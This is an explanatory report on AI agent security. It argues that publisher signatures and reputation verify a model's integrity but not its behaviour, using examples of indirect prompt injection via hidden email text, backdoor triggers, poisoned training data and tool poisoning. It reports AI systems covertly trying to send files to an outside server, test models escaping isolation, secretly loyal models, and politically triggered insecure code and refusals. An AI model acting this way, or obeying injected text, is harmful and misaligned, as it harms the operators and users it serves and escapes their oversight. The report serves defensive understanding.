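# Whether trusting a model's publisher protects AI agents against prompt injection and hidden backdoors

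## What an agent is made of and who can influence its actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that its output causes actions such as opening a file or replying to a customer. Most organisations that run agents get the model from a publisher instead of training it themselves. A publisher is the organisation or person that releases a model under their own name, either as a downloadable file or as an online service. These organisations often judge whether a model is safe to use by who published it.

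Two kinds of attack are relevant to that decision. A backdoor is behaviour that someone trained or edited into the model and that stays hidden until a particular input appears. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator (whoever set the agent up). Knowing the parts of an agent and who supplies each helps explain how either attack leads to an action.

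### The parts of an agent

The term "agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). But the descriptions in use agree on the outline. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes its output and puts the results into the next prompt. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance issued in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes the same two parts, a generative model and scaffolding software that gives it tools.

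A finer division is more useful for working out who controls what. For example, a company might use an agent to handle customer email. The agent reads incoming messages, searches the company's internal files for the information it needs, and sends replies. The company runs the agent on its own servers, with a model downloaded from a well-known laboratory.

The core of an agent is its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. They arrive as files, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code, and NIST warns that organisations may not be able to audit them for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source software. The company's model is open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. With a hosted model, the publisher or a cloud provider keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers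 send text in and get text back. A company with its own copy decides when that copy changes, while a customer of a hosted model relies on the service to keep running the same model.

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It feeds the model text and carries out its tool calls, which are structured requests to do something, such as read a file or send an email. Definitions vary a little. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) counts the instructions as part of the harness, and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes operational configuration as well as software. Keeping the instructions separate is clearer because a different person may write them.

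The harness and the weights can also come from different publishers. OpenAI publishes the coding agent Codex CLI, but its harness is not tied to any one model, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). An organization that says it uses a laboratory's agent may therefore be running that laboratory's software with another developer's weights.

An agent also receives instructions. The company writes a standing text, usually called a system prompt, which might tell the model to be polite and never to promise a refund. Each task adds a request from a user. Many systems label these texts by rank. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists four roles in descending order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier output). The labels indicate how much weight the model should give each text, but the model can still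 produce output that goes against even the highest-ranked one.

Besides instructions, the model gets the material the agent reads, such as emails, attachments, internal documents, and perhaps web pages. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) divides the tools that fetch this material by who controls the contents. In an email program, the functions that read messages and attachments count as untrusted because outsiders can write what they return. The company's internal files look safer, but they can also contain outsiders' text if an employee saves a customer's attachment there.

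Besides fetching information, tools can act on the outside world, as the example agent's send function does. A tool consists of code and a plain-language description, which the harness puts into the prompt so that the model can call the tool correctly. Whoever writes a tool therefore writes part of the model's prompt.

The last part of an agent is its permissions, which are the logins, folders and network addresses it can use. The example agent has a login to the mailbox and can open the internal files. In computer security, least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Egress is data leaving the environment in which the agent runs.

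### One request through the loop

Suppose an employee types, "Answer this morning's email about the late delivery." The steps below apply the cycle Bolin describes for Codex to the email agent.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the system prompt, the descriptions of the available tools and the employee's message.
2. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text. The model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into text.
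3. The output is either a final message to the employee or a tool call. This time it is a call to read the mailbox.
4. The harness runs the call and appends the result, the customer's whole email, to the end of the prompt. Then it sends the longer prompt to the model.
5. The next output is a call to search the internal files for the order number. The harness runs that too and appends what it finds.
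6. Next comes a call to send a reply, with the recipient and the wording filled in. The harness sends it.
7. With that result in the prompt, the model produces an ordinary message ("I have replied to the customer"), and the turn ends.

A real task may take far more rounds than this. Bolin mentions the possibility of hundreds of tool calls within a single turn.

By step 5 the company's instructions and the customer's email sit in one continuous prompt, and the model's next output depends on all of it. The model has also not touched anything itself. *AGATE* (2026) pictures an agent as three layers: the text the model works from, the harness that dispatches tool calls, and the files, credentials and outside destinations that those calls affect. An influence on the first layer reaches the third only when the harness carries out a call. (It can do harm without one, by making the agent's answer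 to the employee false.)

This is why some security researchers treat the model itself as untrusted. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) places the harness and the tools inside the trust boundary and the model outside it, because text from an attacker may have shaped any request the model makes. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness with machine-checked limits, similarly distinguishes what a model tries to do from what it is allowed to do. Text can change only what the model tries to do. A hijacked model can still do damage within the permissions it already has, which for the example agent include sending email to strangers.

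### Where an attacker's influence enters

A backdoor is built into the model's weights before deployment. Its trigger is the word, date, topic or situation that activates it. NIST notes that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, because a common one would hurt the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

As a harmless example of a backdoor, somebody might train the email agent's model to end its reply with a remark about the weather whenever an email mentions marigolds. Thousands of customers could write in about deliveries and invoices and get normal answers. But if a garden centre asked about a pallet of marigolds, the reply would end by saying that it looks like rain.

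Prompt injection enters through text at run time and requires no tampering with the model. For example, the same agent, with its weights untouched, might process a customer's email that contains an instruction in white letters on a white background to end the reply with a remark about the weather. The employee doesn't see the instruction, but the harness passes it to the model with the rest of the email, and the model adds the remark to its reply.

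In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives a similar case from recruitment, where a candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the screening system to approve it. He explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. They predict the next token from all the text so far. Developers join their own instructions to a stranger's text and treat the response as if such a boundary existed.

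The two weather remarks look identical to the customer, but they have different causes and so need different remedies. In the backdoor case, the model's weights already hold the unwanted behaviour, and the marigold email only triggers it. The email contains no instruction, so a person reading it would find nothing wrong, and its author may be innocent. Replacing the model with a clean one stops the behaviour, but deleting the email leaves the backdoor in place. In the injection case, the white-on-white sentence supplies the behaviour. Deleting that sentence removes the injection, but if it stays, it might well work on a clean model too. The distinction can blur in practice, because an attacker who planted a backdoor could also email the trigger.

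Prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the person using the system and types instructions meant to override the operator's. Attackers can also inject instructions indirectly, by placing them in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. Indirect injection does not require access to the agent, and NIST observes that the person harmed is often the agent's own user. This is the form to worry about for the email agent, because anyone who knows the company's email address can send the model text.

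Researchers usually report an attack success rate for such attacks, which is the share of attempts or test tasks in which the attack achieves its stated goal. An attack is adaptive if the attacker has revised it to get past the particular defence it faces.

Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA reserves the term "control incident" for significant actions that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* takes this to mean that actions produced by prompt injection or by a deliberately backdoored model count as instructed. On that reading, a company that finds a strange email in its outbox cannot classify the event until it knows who, if anyone, directed the agent to send it.

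### Who can influence an action

A company can list most of the suppliers of ordinary software before installing it. In *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents are different because they pick up some of what they depend on while running. An attacker can therefore become what they call a "runtime supplier" by planting a document for the agent to retrieve or publishing a deceptive tool for it to select. Honest people who write documents and tools influence the agent in the same ways. The table lists everyone who can influence an action, honest or hostile, starting with those who act before deployment.

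| Who | When they act | What they control | In the email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher | Before deployment; with a hosted model, afterwards as well | The training process and the released weights; with a hosted model, also the service that runs them | The laboratory that trained the model |
| A contributor of training data | Before or during training, possibly years before deployment | Some of the examples the model learns from | The author of a web page that the laboratory collected |
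| Someone who modifies or redistributes the files | After release and before deployment | The weights in the copy that the company downloads | A stranger who adapted the model and posted the new version |
| The author of a tool | At installation, at each update and whenever the tool runs | The tool's code, its description in the prompt and the results it returns | The supplier of the file-search tool |
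| The author of a page or email | At run time, when the agent reads it | The words of that item | Any customer, or anyone posing as one |
| The user | At run time, when setting the task | The request, and often some settings and approvals | The employee who asks for a reply |

The first three rows cover influence through the model's weights, which people other than the publisher can also affect. NIST points out that in most cases no single entity controls all the data behind a large general-purpose model, because so much of it comes from other people's websites. After release, other people also modify models for legitimate reasons. They fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a special purpose, or quantise it, which means storing its numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Both processes produce new weights, often under a name that still contains the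 original publisher's.

Tool authors have the widest reach of those who act at run time. They supply code as well as text, and according to *MalTool* (2026), an installed tool inherits privileges of the agent, such as access to its file system and stored credentials. Their influence can also change after installation, since some tool servers, as Bolin mentions, can change the list of tools they offer in the middle of a conversation. The author of an email supplies only text. But if the agent keeps a memory between tasks, the Frontier Model Forum warns that injected text can be stored there and come back in later decisions.

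The table leaves out the company because it is the party that trusts the others. The company chooses the model and the harness, writes the system prompt and grants the permissions. It gives up a little of this control when it uses a hosted model. In the OpenAI service that Codex uses by default, the server arranges the start of the prompt and writes the top-ranked system message, while the customer supplies the tools and the other instructions.

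### Two questions about one model

Before the company connects the downloaded model to its mailbox, it has reason to check whether the files are the ones publisher X released. This check concerns integrity, which means that a file is unchanged since somebody signed or recorded it, and provenance, the record of where a model came from and how it was made. A publisher's digital signature is one tool for this check.

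The company also has reason to ask how the model will behave on inputs it has not tried. This question covers every email that anyone might send, including the one about marigolds and the one with a sentence in white letters. Someone who says "it's fine, it comes from a laboratory we trust" may have either question in mind, or both.

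## How a signature ties a model to its publisher

The company with the email agent got its model from a hub, a website where publishers post model files for others to download. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) reports that nothing on hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle showed whether an uploaded model matched what its makers intended, and that users could not trace it back to its creator.

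Digital signatures fill that gap. A publisher creates a pair of matching keys, signs with the private key, which it keeps secret, and gives out the public key. Anyone can then use the public key to confirm that a signature came from the holder of the private key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released software for signing models in April 2025. In June it defined the signature's format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025).

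### From a folder of files to a verified model

The publisher starts by hashing every file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, and the same file always gives the same hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, even though the stored words differ by only one bit. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, so the hash can stand in for the file.

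Software then writes the hashes into a manifest, a list of the model's files with the hash of each. A model usually comes as several files, which hold the weights, the configuration and the tokeniser (the part that converts text to tokens). *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a single manifest for the whole collection because separate signatures could let the parts get out of sync and would give users more to check. Listing a hash for each file also lets users who need only some of the files verify those alone.

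Next, the publisher signs the manifest with the private key. The signature covers the manifest, which in turn covers the files, so one small signature protects a model of any size. OMS stores the signature in a separate file and leaves the model files unchanged.

A key doesn't identify its owner, so the user also needs a reason to believe that it belongs to publisher X. OMS supports several ways to show this. X can give out the public key directly, or an authority can issue a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to X. X can also use Sigstore, a service that lets a signer log in with an existing account and issues a certificate that expires within minutes. The short lifetime matters because, as CoSAI warns, an attacker who obtains a long-lived key can sign malicious files with it.

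Sigstore's public service also enters the signature in a transparency log, a public record that lets others detect whether its operator has altered old entries. The log helps show that the signer used the key while its certificate was valid. X can also use the log to find signatures that somebody else made in X's name, but only if X checks it. A publisher who signs with a plain key doesn't have to log anything.

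In the last step, the user runs software that checks the signature and the signer's identity, recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the manifest. Verification succeeds only if every hash matches. CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it into memory, because somebody could alter the files in between. It also advises publishers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its release.

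### Four copies of one model

Suppose publisher X releases a model named Heron as four files: a configuration file, a tokeniser and two files of weights. X signs a manifest of all four. The company then checks a copy of Heron against X's signature. The table gives the result for an intact copy and for three that differ from it.

| What happened | Signature on the manifest | File hashes | Result |
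|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid | Four of four match | Pass |
| One byte changed in the second weights file | Valid | Three of four match | Fail |
| A third party compressed both weights files | Valid | Two of four match | Fail |
| X signed a model that already contained a backdoor | Valid | Four of four match | Pass |

Verification fails even if the altered byte makes no visible difference to the model's replies, and the software can identify the file that doesn't match. The check doesn't show whether a faulty disk or an attacker changed the byte, but in either case the company can download the file again.

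The compressed copy fails verification even if the person who made it was honest and only wanted Heron to run on a cheaper computer. That person can hash the new files and sign a new manifest, and the copy will then pass as their own release. CoSAI wants a new signature after every such change, with a link to the original model, so that users can trace the changes. Even then, X has vouched only for the original, and users must take the third party's word that compression was the only change.

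The backdoored Heron gets the same result from the signature check as the intact one. X hashed the files when it signed them, so the signature covers everything in the weights at that point, including any backdoor from a dishonest employee or a poisoned dataset. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) says that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors.

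### Names, relabelled models and adapters

A fake model can also pass verification if the user checks it against the wrong identity. An impostor might open a hub account called "publisher-x-ai", post an altered Heron there and add their own valid signature. When users verify a Sigstore signature with the OMS software, they have to enter the identity they expect and the login service that confirms it. If they copy that identity from the impostor's page, the check passes but only confirms that the impostor signed the files. They need to get it from somewhere else, such as X's own website or an earlier contract.

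Account names can change hands too. If X closed its account and the hub let a stranger register the old name, any script that still downloaded Heron from the old address would fetch whatever the stranger posted. A signature check would catch the switch if X's identity was tied to a key that the stranger didn't have. It might not if the identity was an email address at a domain that X had let expire, because the stranger could buy the domain and log in as X. The servers that supply agents with tools already face a similar threat. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ox Security analyzed more than 15,000 of these servers and found that some of their hostnames had lapsed, so anyone could buy them and impersonate the servers.

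A genuine signature can show who released a model without showing whose weights it was built on. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* examines NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Public documentation shows that some of them use base weights from Alibaba's Qwen family, while others use weights from Meta's Llama or from NVIDIA itself. NVIDIA's signature on a Qwen-based Nemotron would correctly show that NVIDIA released it, but a company avoiding Alibaba's models would have to read the documentation to learn that the model used Qwen weights.

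An adapter is a small file of additional weights that software combines with a base model, usually to specialise it for some task. The base model's files stay the same on disk, so they still pass verification, but the combination can behave quite differently from what X released. A company that verifies Heron and then adds a stranger's adapter has checked only part of what it runs. The adapter needs its own signature, and the company has to decide separately whether it trusts the adapter's maker.

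### Files that run code, and models without files

People have often distributed models in the pickle format, which can run arbitrary code when a program loads the file. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* cites security researchers at F5 Labs, who warn that attackers have hidden executable code in model files this way. They advise against treating a model hub's own scans as a guarantee of safety.

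Loading a Pickle file can run code inside it, which is a practical reason to verify the signature first. But a valid signature shows only who signed the file, and the code may still be harmful. A rule about formats works better, such as CoSAI's example of a policy that refuses all Pickle models, though the signature itself doesn't include such a rule. Safetensors, a common alternative, stores the weights as plain numbers with no code to run. Tan and colleagues also propose that publishers declare whether a release includes custom code, because a malicious script can accompany a safe weights file. None of these rules protects against a backdoor in the weights, which can be in a Safetensors file as easily as in a Pickle file.

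A customer using a hosted model has no file to hash. An encrypted connection can show that the customer has reached the publisher's server, but not which weights the server is running. The publisher can verify signatures on its own machines, and probably should, but the customer has to trust the publisher's account of the result. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to prove to outsiders what software a machine is running, might one day let customers check for themselves. CoSAI lists signing and attestation for such systems as a topic for further research.

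### Why provenance comes before behaviour

Microsoft and NVIDIA have published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models on their own infrastructure. Scovetta (2026) announced it on Microsoft's security blog on 16 October, in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, one of its recommendations is to "establish provenance before behavior" by using signatures to confirm that the files match what the publisher released. NVIDIA has an interest in this advice, since it helped define OMS and, according to CoSAI, has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. However, the argument for checking provenance first does not depend on NVIDIA's endorsement.

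According to the guidance, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Even if the company tries out its download on a thousand sample emails and likes all the replies, a modified copy of X's original could have written them. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on tasks. A test of how well the model answers customers could easily miss such a change, whereas comparing hashes detects any change to the files.

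Checking the files first also makes the later tests more useful. The company can record the hashes of the model it tested with its thousand emails. If an employee replaces a file next month, the hashes will no longer match and the company will know that it has to test again. It can also trust X's published test results more, because it knows they describe the model it has (assuming X tested the version it released).

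The provenance check still can't replace the tests. The company can't learn from a matching hash what Heron does when a customer writes in about marigolds. Good test results can't make up for missing provenance either, because they cover only the inputs that somebody tried. The backdoored Heron would pass both checks unless one of the thousand emails contained its trigger, but each check finds some problems that the other would miss.

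Microsoft and NVIDIA don't treat provenance as sufficient either. In December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for assessing and reducing risks in models, which it developed with Microsoft and other partners, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Under the October guidance, organisations don't have to reject unsigned models but should record their integrity as an open risk. This matters for CoSAI's claim that once a publisher signs all its models, nobody else can pass off a model as that publisher's. The claim holds only for users who treat a missing signature as a warning. X's signatures don't protect someone who accepts an unsigned "Heron" because the page looks right.

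### What a signed training record would add

A signature that X makes at release doesn't show how the model was made. Attestations, which are signed statements about a file, could cover earlier steps. Besides "this model has this hash", X could sign "this process produced this model from these inputs" or "this model got this score on this test".

Tan and colleagues list what an attested training run might record: the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, a summary of the settings, the hardware, and the logs. The record would also include the finished model's hash, so nobody could attach the record to a different model. They propose a checkpoint inside the organisation that examines this evidence before a model enters a trusted environment, then allows, blocks or quarantines the model. In their example, a team downloads a model with no signer's identity,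 in a format that can run code. The checkpoint quarantines it and lists what is missing. This is a position paper with a plan for experiments, so it offers no evidence yet of how well the checkpoint would work.

If X had attested Heron's training, the company could check that its files matched the output of the recorded run. An insider who swapped the weights between training and release would have to forge the training record as well. If researchers later discovered that somebody had poisoned a public dataset, the company could also use the record to check whether Heron had been trained on it.

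But the record would identify a dataset by its hash, which doesn't reveal whether the data is poisoned. X might attest in good faith to data that nobody had read closely. X might also lie, or an attacker who controlled the training machines might sign false records. CoSAI accepts this possibility. In its scheme, users decide whose statements to believe and can trust an author less after a statement turns out to be false. That is a reasonable way to handle reputations, but it doesn't protect people who rely on a false statement before it is discovered.

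Outsiders could in principle check the record by repeating the training. Few could afford to do this for a large model, and small differences between computers can produce different weights even when everyone is honest. Even a complete and truthful record would not show how the model behaves on inputs nobody has tried. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this problem for subtle backdoors, so they would also restrict the permissions and network access of anything that passes the checkpoint.

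### The publisher check applied to tools

Agents depend on tools as well as models, and companies can also ask who published the tools. To test how much companies can learn from the answer, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source software components from four sources between July and October 2026. Two of the sources were npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages. The others were MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol standard, and agent skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a task. Ox sells security products, so it benefits if companies conclude that their present checks are inadequate.

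According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (roughly, harmful instructions in the text a tool supplies to the model), and 16% contained code that runs when somebody installs or imports the component. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. Because these figures cover only flagged components, they don't show how likely an arbitrary server or skill is to be dangerous. They do suggest that a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of the bad ones, especially among skills. Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of skills, probably counting only flagged ones.

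Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, so a company that wants to judge a tool by its publisher may not be able to find out who that is. And 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, so nobody else could verify the code. Like customers of a hosted model, users of these servers may know whose server they have reached, but they have nothing to compare the running code with.

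Ox reports that 82%, presumably of the malicious components, were malicious in the first version it observed. A check for unexpected changes would not flag these, because there was never a clean version to compare them with, but it would still matter for the others. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) covers an analysis by Noma Security, another vendor, which notes that an agent can be set to use the latest version of an MCP server. Such an agent fetches any new version whenever it loads, so a company that approved the publisher and the code in January may be running different code by March. Skills are less exposed to this, since they are usually static files that somebody has to update by hand.

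Build provenance, a form of attestation used for ordinary software, is a signed record of which source code and build service produced a package. In December 2024 attackers got into the automated release process of Ultralytics, a widely used Python library for computer vision, and added a cryptocurrency miner. The project's own build service then published the altered versions on PyPI with valid provenance. The record correctly showed that the package came from the project's usual process, and it helped investigators work out what had happened, but a user who checked it before installing would have seen nothing wrong.

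The SolarWinds attack of 2020, which CoSAI mentions in its warning about signing keys, was similar. Attackers altered the company's network-management software during the build, and SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to customers. CoSAI argues that signing makes attacks harder because attackers who want to stay hidden must compromise several parties, such as the system that builds the software and the one that issues the signing certificates. In both of these cases, however, the attackers only had to compromise the build system, because the publisher's normal process then signed the malicious version.

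## What a publisher's reputation says about a model's behaviour

The company has checked X's signature and knows that its copy of Heron is the one X released. Whether it should connect Heron to the mailbox also depends on what it believes about X, and "we trust X" can stand for several beliefs:

- X means well and would not plant anything harmful in its own model.
- X is good at training and testing models.
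- X keeps its machines and staff accounts secure, so nobody else can alter a model before X signs it.
- X tells customers what it knows about its models, including their faults.
- X knows what Heron will do with any email it might receive.

Even if the company has good reason to believe in X's intentions, skill, security and honesty, X may not know what Heron will do. Nobody at X wrote out Heron's behaviour as instructions. Models pick up their behaviour from patterns in training data, as Banerjee and Aarne point out in *AI Integrity* (2026), so X learns about Heron largely as its customers do, by giving it inputs and reading the outputs. X can try far more inputs than its customers can, but it can only disclose what it has noticed.

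A case from October 2026 shows how a publisher might miss unwanted behaviour in its own model. Cohere, a Canadian developer, asked Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead tried to send a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. Cohere competes with Alibaba, but said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers suspected the latter, The Indian Express reports in *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*. If Alibaba trained the model on tasks that routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do the same in other settings.

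Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. If the rate were one in 100,000, a publisher who watched 10,000 actions before release would have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it at least once. A service that handles 10 million actions a week would see it about 100 times a week. American laboratories are sometimes surprised by their models too. F5 Labs reports that models OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment got out and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI presumably did not expect.

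### Three ways a backdoor could get in

A backdoor could have got into the company's copy of Heron in three ways. Someone could have replaced the files after release. X, an employee, or an outsider using an employee's login could have inserted it on purpose. Or X could have trained Heron on poisoned data without noticing.

The table uses invented numbers for these possibilities. In this example, a signature check removes 95% of the risk from substituted files, a good reputation halves the risk of deliberate insertion, and careful data handling halves the risk from poisoned material.

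| Source of the backdoor | No checks | Signature verified | Good reputation as well | Careful data handling as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files substituted after release | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Deliberate insertion at X | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Poisoned material X never noticed | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Total (approximate) | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.65% | 0.4% |

The signature check reduces the risk most in this example only because unknown people could have altered the files in the starting case. A company that downloads directly from X's official account might start with a risk well below 2% and gain less from the check. X's reputation changes the total very little because the risk it reduces was already small. Most of the risk that remains after the signature check comes from poisoned material, which X's good intentions don't prevent.

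There is some evidence that outsiders can change a model's behaviour through its training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used to train its model DeepSeek-R1. The text later let users get around the model's safeguards, regardless of DeepSeek's intentions. By contrast, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Semgrep may not count Pliny's text as poisoning, because it helped users misuse the model and didn't turn the model against them.

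Careful data handling can help, but usually only the publisher can do it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to covertly favour a particular party. Tests from the outside could miss the loyalty, but monitoring the training data identified the poisoned examples. The company has no access to Heron's training data, so it has to rely on X to have checked it.

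A publisher with a good reputation has less reason to sabotage its own model, but the model's popularity gives outsiders more reason to try. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, imagine a foreign intelligence service in 2028 that attacks one coding agent because most of American industry uses it. The table may therefore be too generous in halving the risk of deliberate insertion.

None of these figures measures the risk of prompt injection. A Heron with no backdoor can still follow the sentence in white letters, and that risk recurs with every hostile email. If 5% of such emails work (another invented number) and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 50 has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

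### What a good reputation is worth

A publisher's reputation still has some value. An established publisher could lose customers if someone found a backdoor in its model, and it can usually afford more testing than a stranger who posts a model on a hub. Its identity is also known, so customers can complain to it and regulators can investigate it. These would be good reasons for the company to choose X's Heron over an anonymous account's "improved" Heron.

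Some evidence suggests that a publisher's priorities affect how its models behave. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) compares how well open-weight models resist manipulation in a single message and over a longer conversation. Models whose makers had concentrated on safety training, such as one of Google's small Gemma models, performed more evenly across the two, whereas other makers left more of the safety work to whoever deployed their models.

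Publishers of hosted models can also respond to misuse they see. Anthropic banned accounts that were misusing its Claude models and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it.

A clean record is weaker evidence about backdoors than about most faults, because a good backdoor goes unnoticed. Suppose there was a 0.5% chance that X's previous model had a backdoor, and a 10% chance that somebody would have found it by now if it did. If nobody has, the chance falls only to 0.45%. Years of reliable service would be much stronger evidence about whether X's models crash or give wrong answers. Banerjee and Aarne see the same problem in publishers' incentives. They argue that the market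 rewards reliability because an outage costs money at once, but they doubt that it will pay for enough protection against tampering.

A publisher's reputation also covers all of its models, even though behaviour varies from one version to another. F5 Labs, whose parent company sells AI security products, publishes an index of how well models withstand common prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). In July 2026 the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family scored 81 and another in the family scored 31, while the top model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 93. The Qwen3.5 model that scored 31 got almost 90 on a second F5 index, which measures resistance to longer attacks on agents. F5 Labs concludes that neither the provider nor the model family is a reliable guide to a model's security.

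### Country of origin

Buyers often ask about the publisher's country as well as its name, especially if the country is China. F5 Labs lists reasons for concern about Chinese open-weight models: their makers mostly don't disclose the training data, nobody guarantees the integrity of the training process, and the models may have had extra training for reasons outsiders can't see. It adds that the same concerns apply, at least in theory, to American models available only through an online service. It advises considering a model's origin separately from its measured resistance to attack.

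A model's origin can matter for reasons that testing its behaviour wouldn't settle. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, The Indian Express reports. Agencies have to comply however well DeepSeek's models behave.

The name on a release may not reveal the model's origin, as with NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Rakuten AI 3.0 launched as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files later showed that it was based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. A buyer who trusts the Japanese or Singaporean name is also relying on a Chinese laboratory's training.

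Gradient Flow reports in *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* that the security company HiddenLayer analysed DeepSeek-R1 and found no evidence of country-specific backdoors. This is mildly reassuring, though an analysis can miss a backdoor.

### Sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike, another security company, also tested DeepSeek-R1 for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers ran the model's weights themselves, without any filters that DeepSeek's app might add. They wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. Most versions named a customer that was irrelevant to the task, such as a financial institution, a company based in Taiwan or an organisation run by the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The researchers sent each combination five times, for a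 total of 30,250 requests per model.

A second language model rated how vulnerable each program was. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when the researchers compared its ratings with a person's on 85 programs.

When the prompt contained no sensitive words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. Lawfare gives a figure of 16% for a Western open model. DeepSeek-R1's share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong also led to less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write any code in 45% of the Falun Gong cases, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its reasoning. CrowdStrike had added no filter, so the refusals had to come from the model's weights.

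The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike sent each version of the system prompt 250 times, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the 19% rate. If the 19% also comes from 250 independent programs, a gap this wide would appear by chance about one time in thirty. CrowdStrike tried 121 versions, so chance alone could produce a few such gaps. CrowdStrike also reports that several politically sensitive words had statistically significant effects in the same direction, which is more persuasive.

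Irrelevant wording can also affect code when it isn't political. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines how small random changes to prompts, such as typos, affect code from models by Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that removing a single grammatical part of a prompt can significantly change the likelihood of insecure code. CrowdStrike assumed that an irrelevant phrase should make no difference, which is probably too strict a standard for any model.

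Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that DeepSeek intended it. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the result and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model learned to associate names such as "Uyghurs" with bad things and so wrote worse code when they appeared in a prompt. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. If this explanation is right, DeepSeek could have meant only to change the model's political answers and never noticed the effect on its code.

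A Tibetan charity would get the worse code whichever explanation is right. But the explanation matters for judging DeepSeek, because even a well-intentioned publisher could cause an unintended side effect.

### Open weights and the value of inspection

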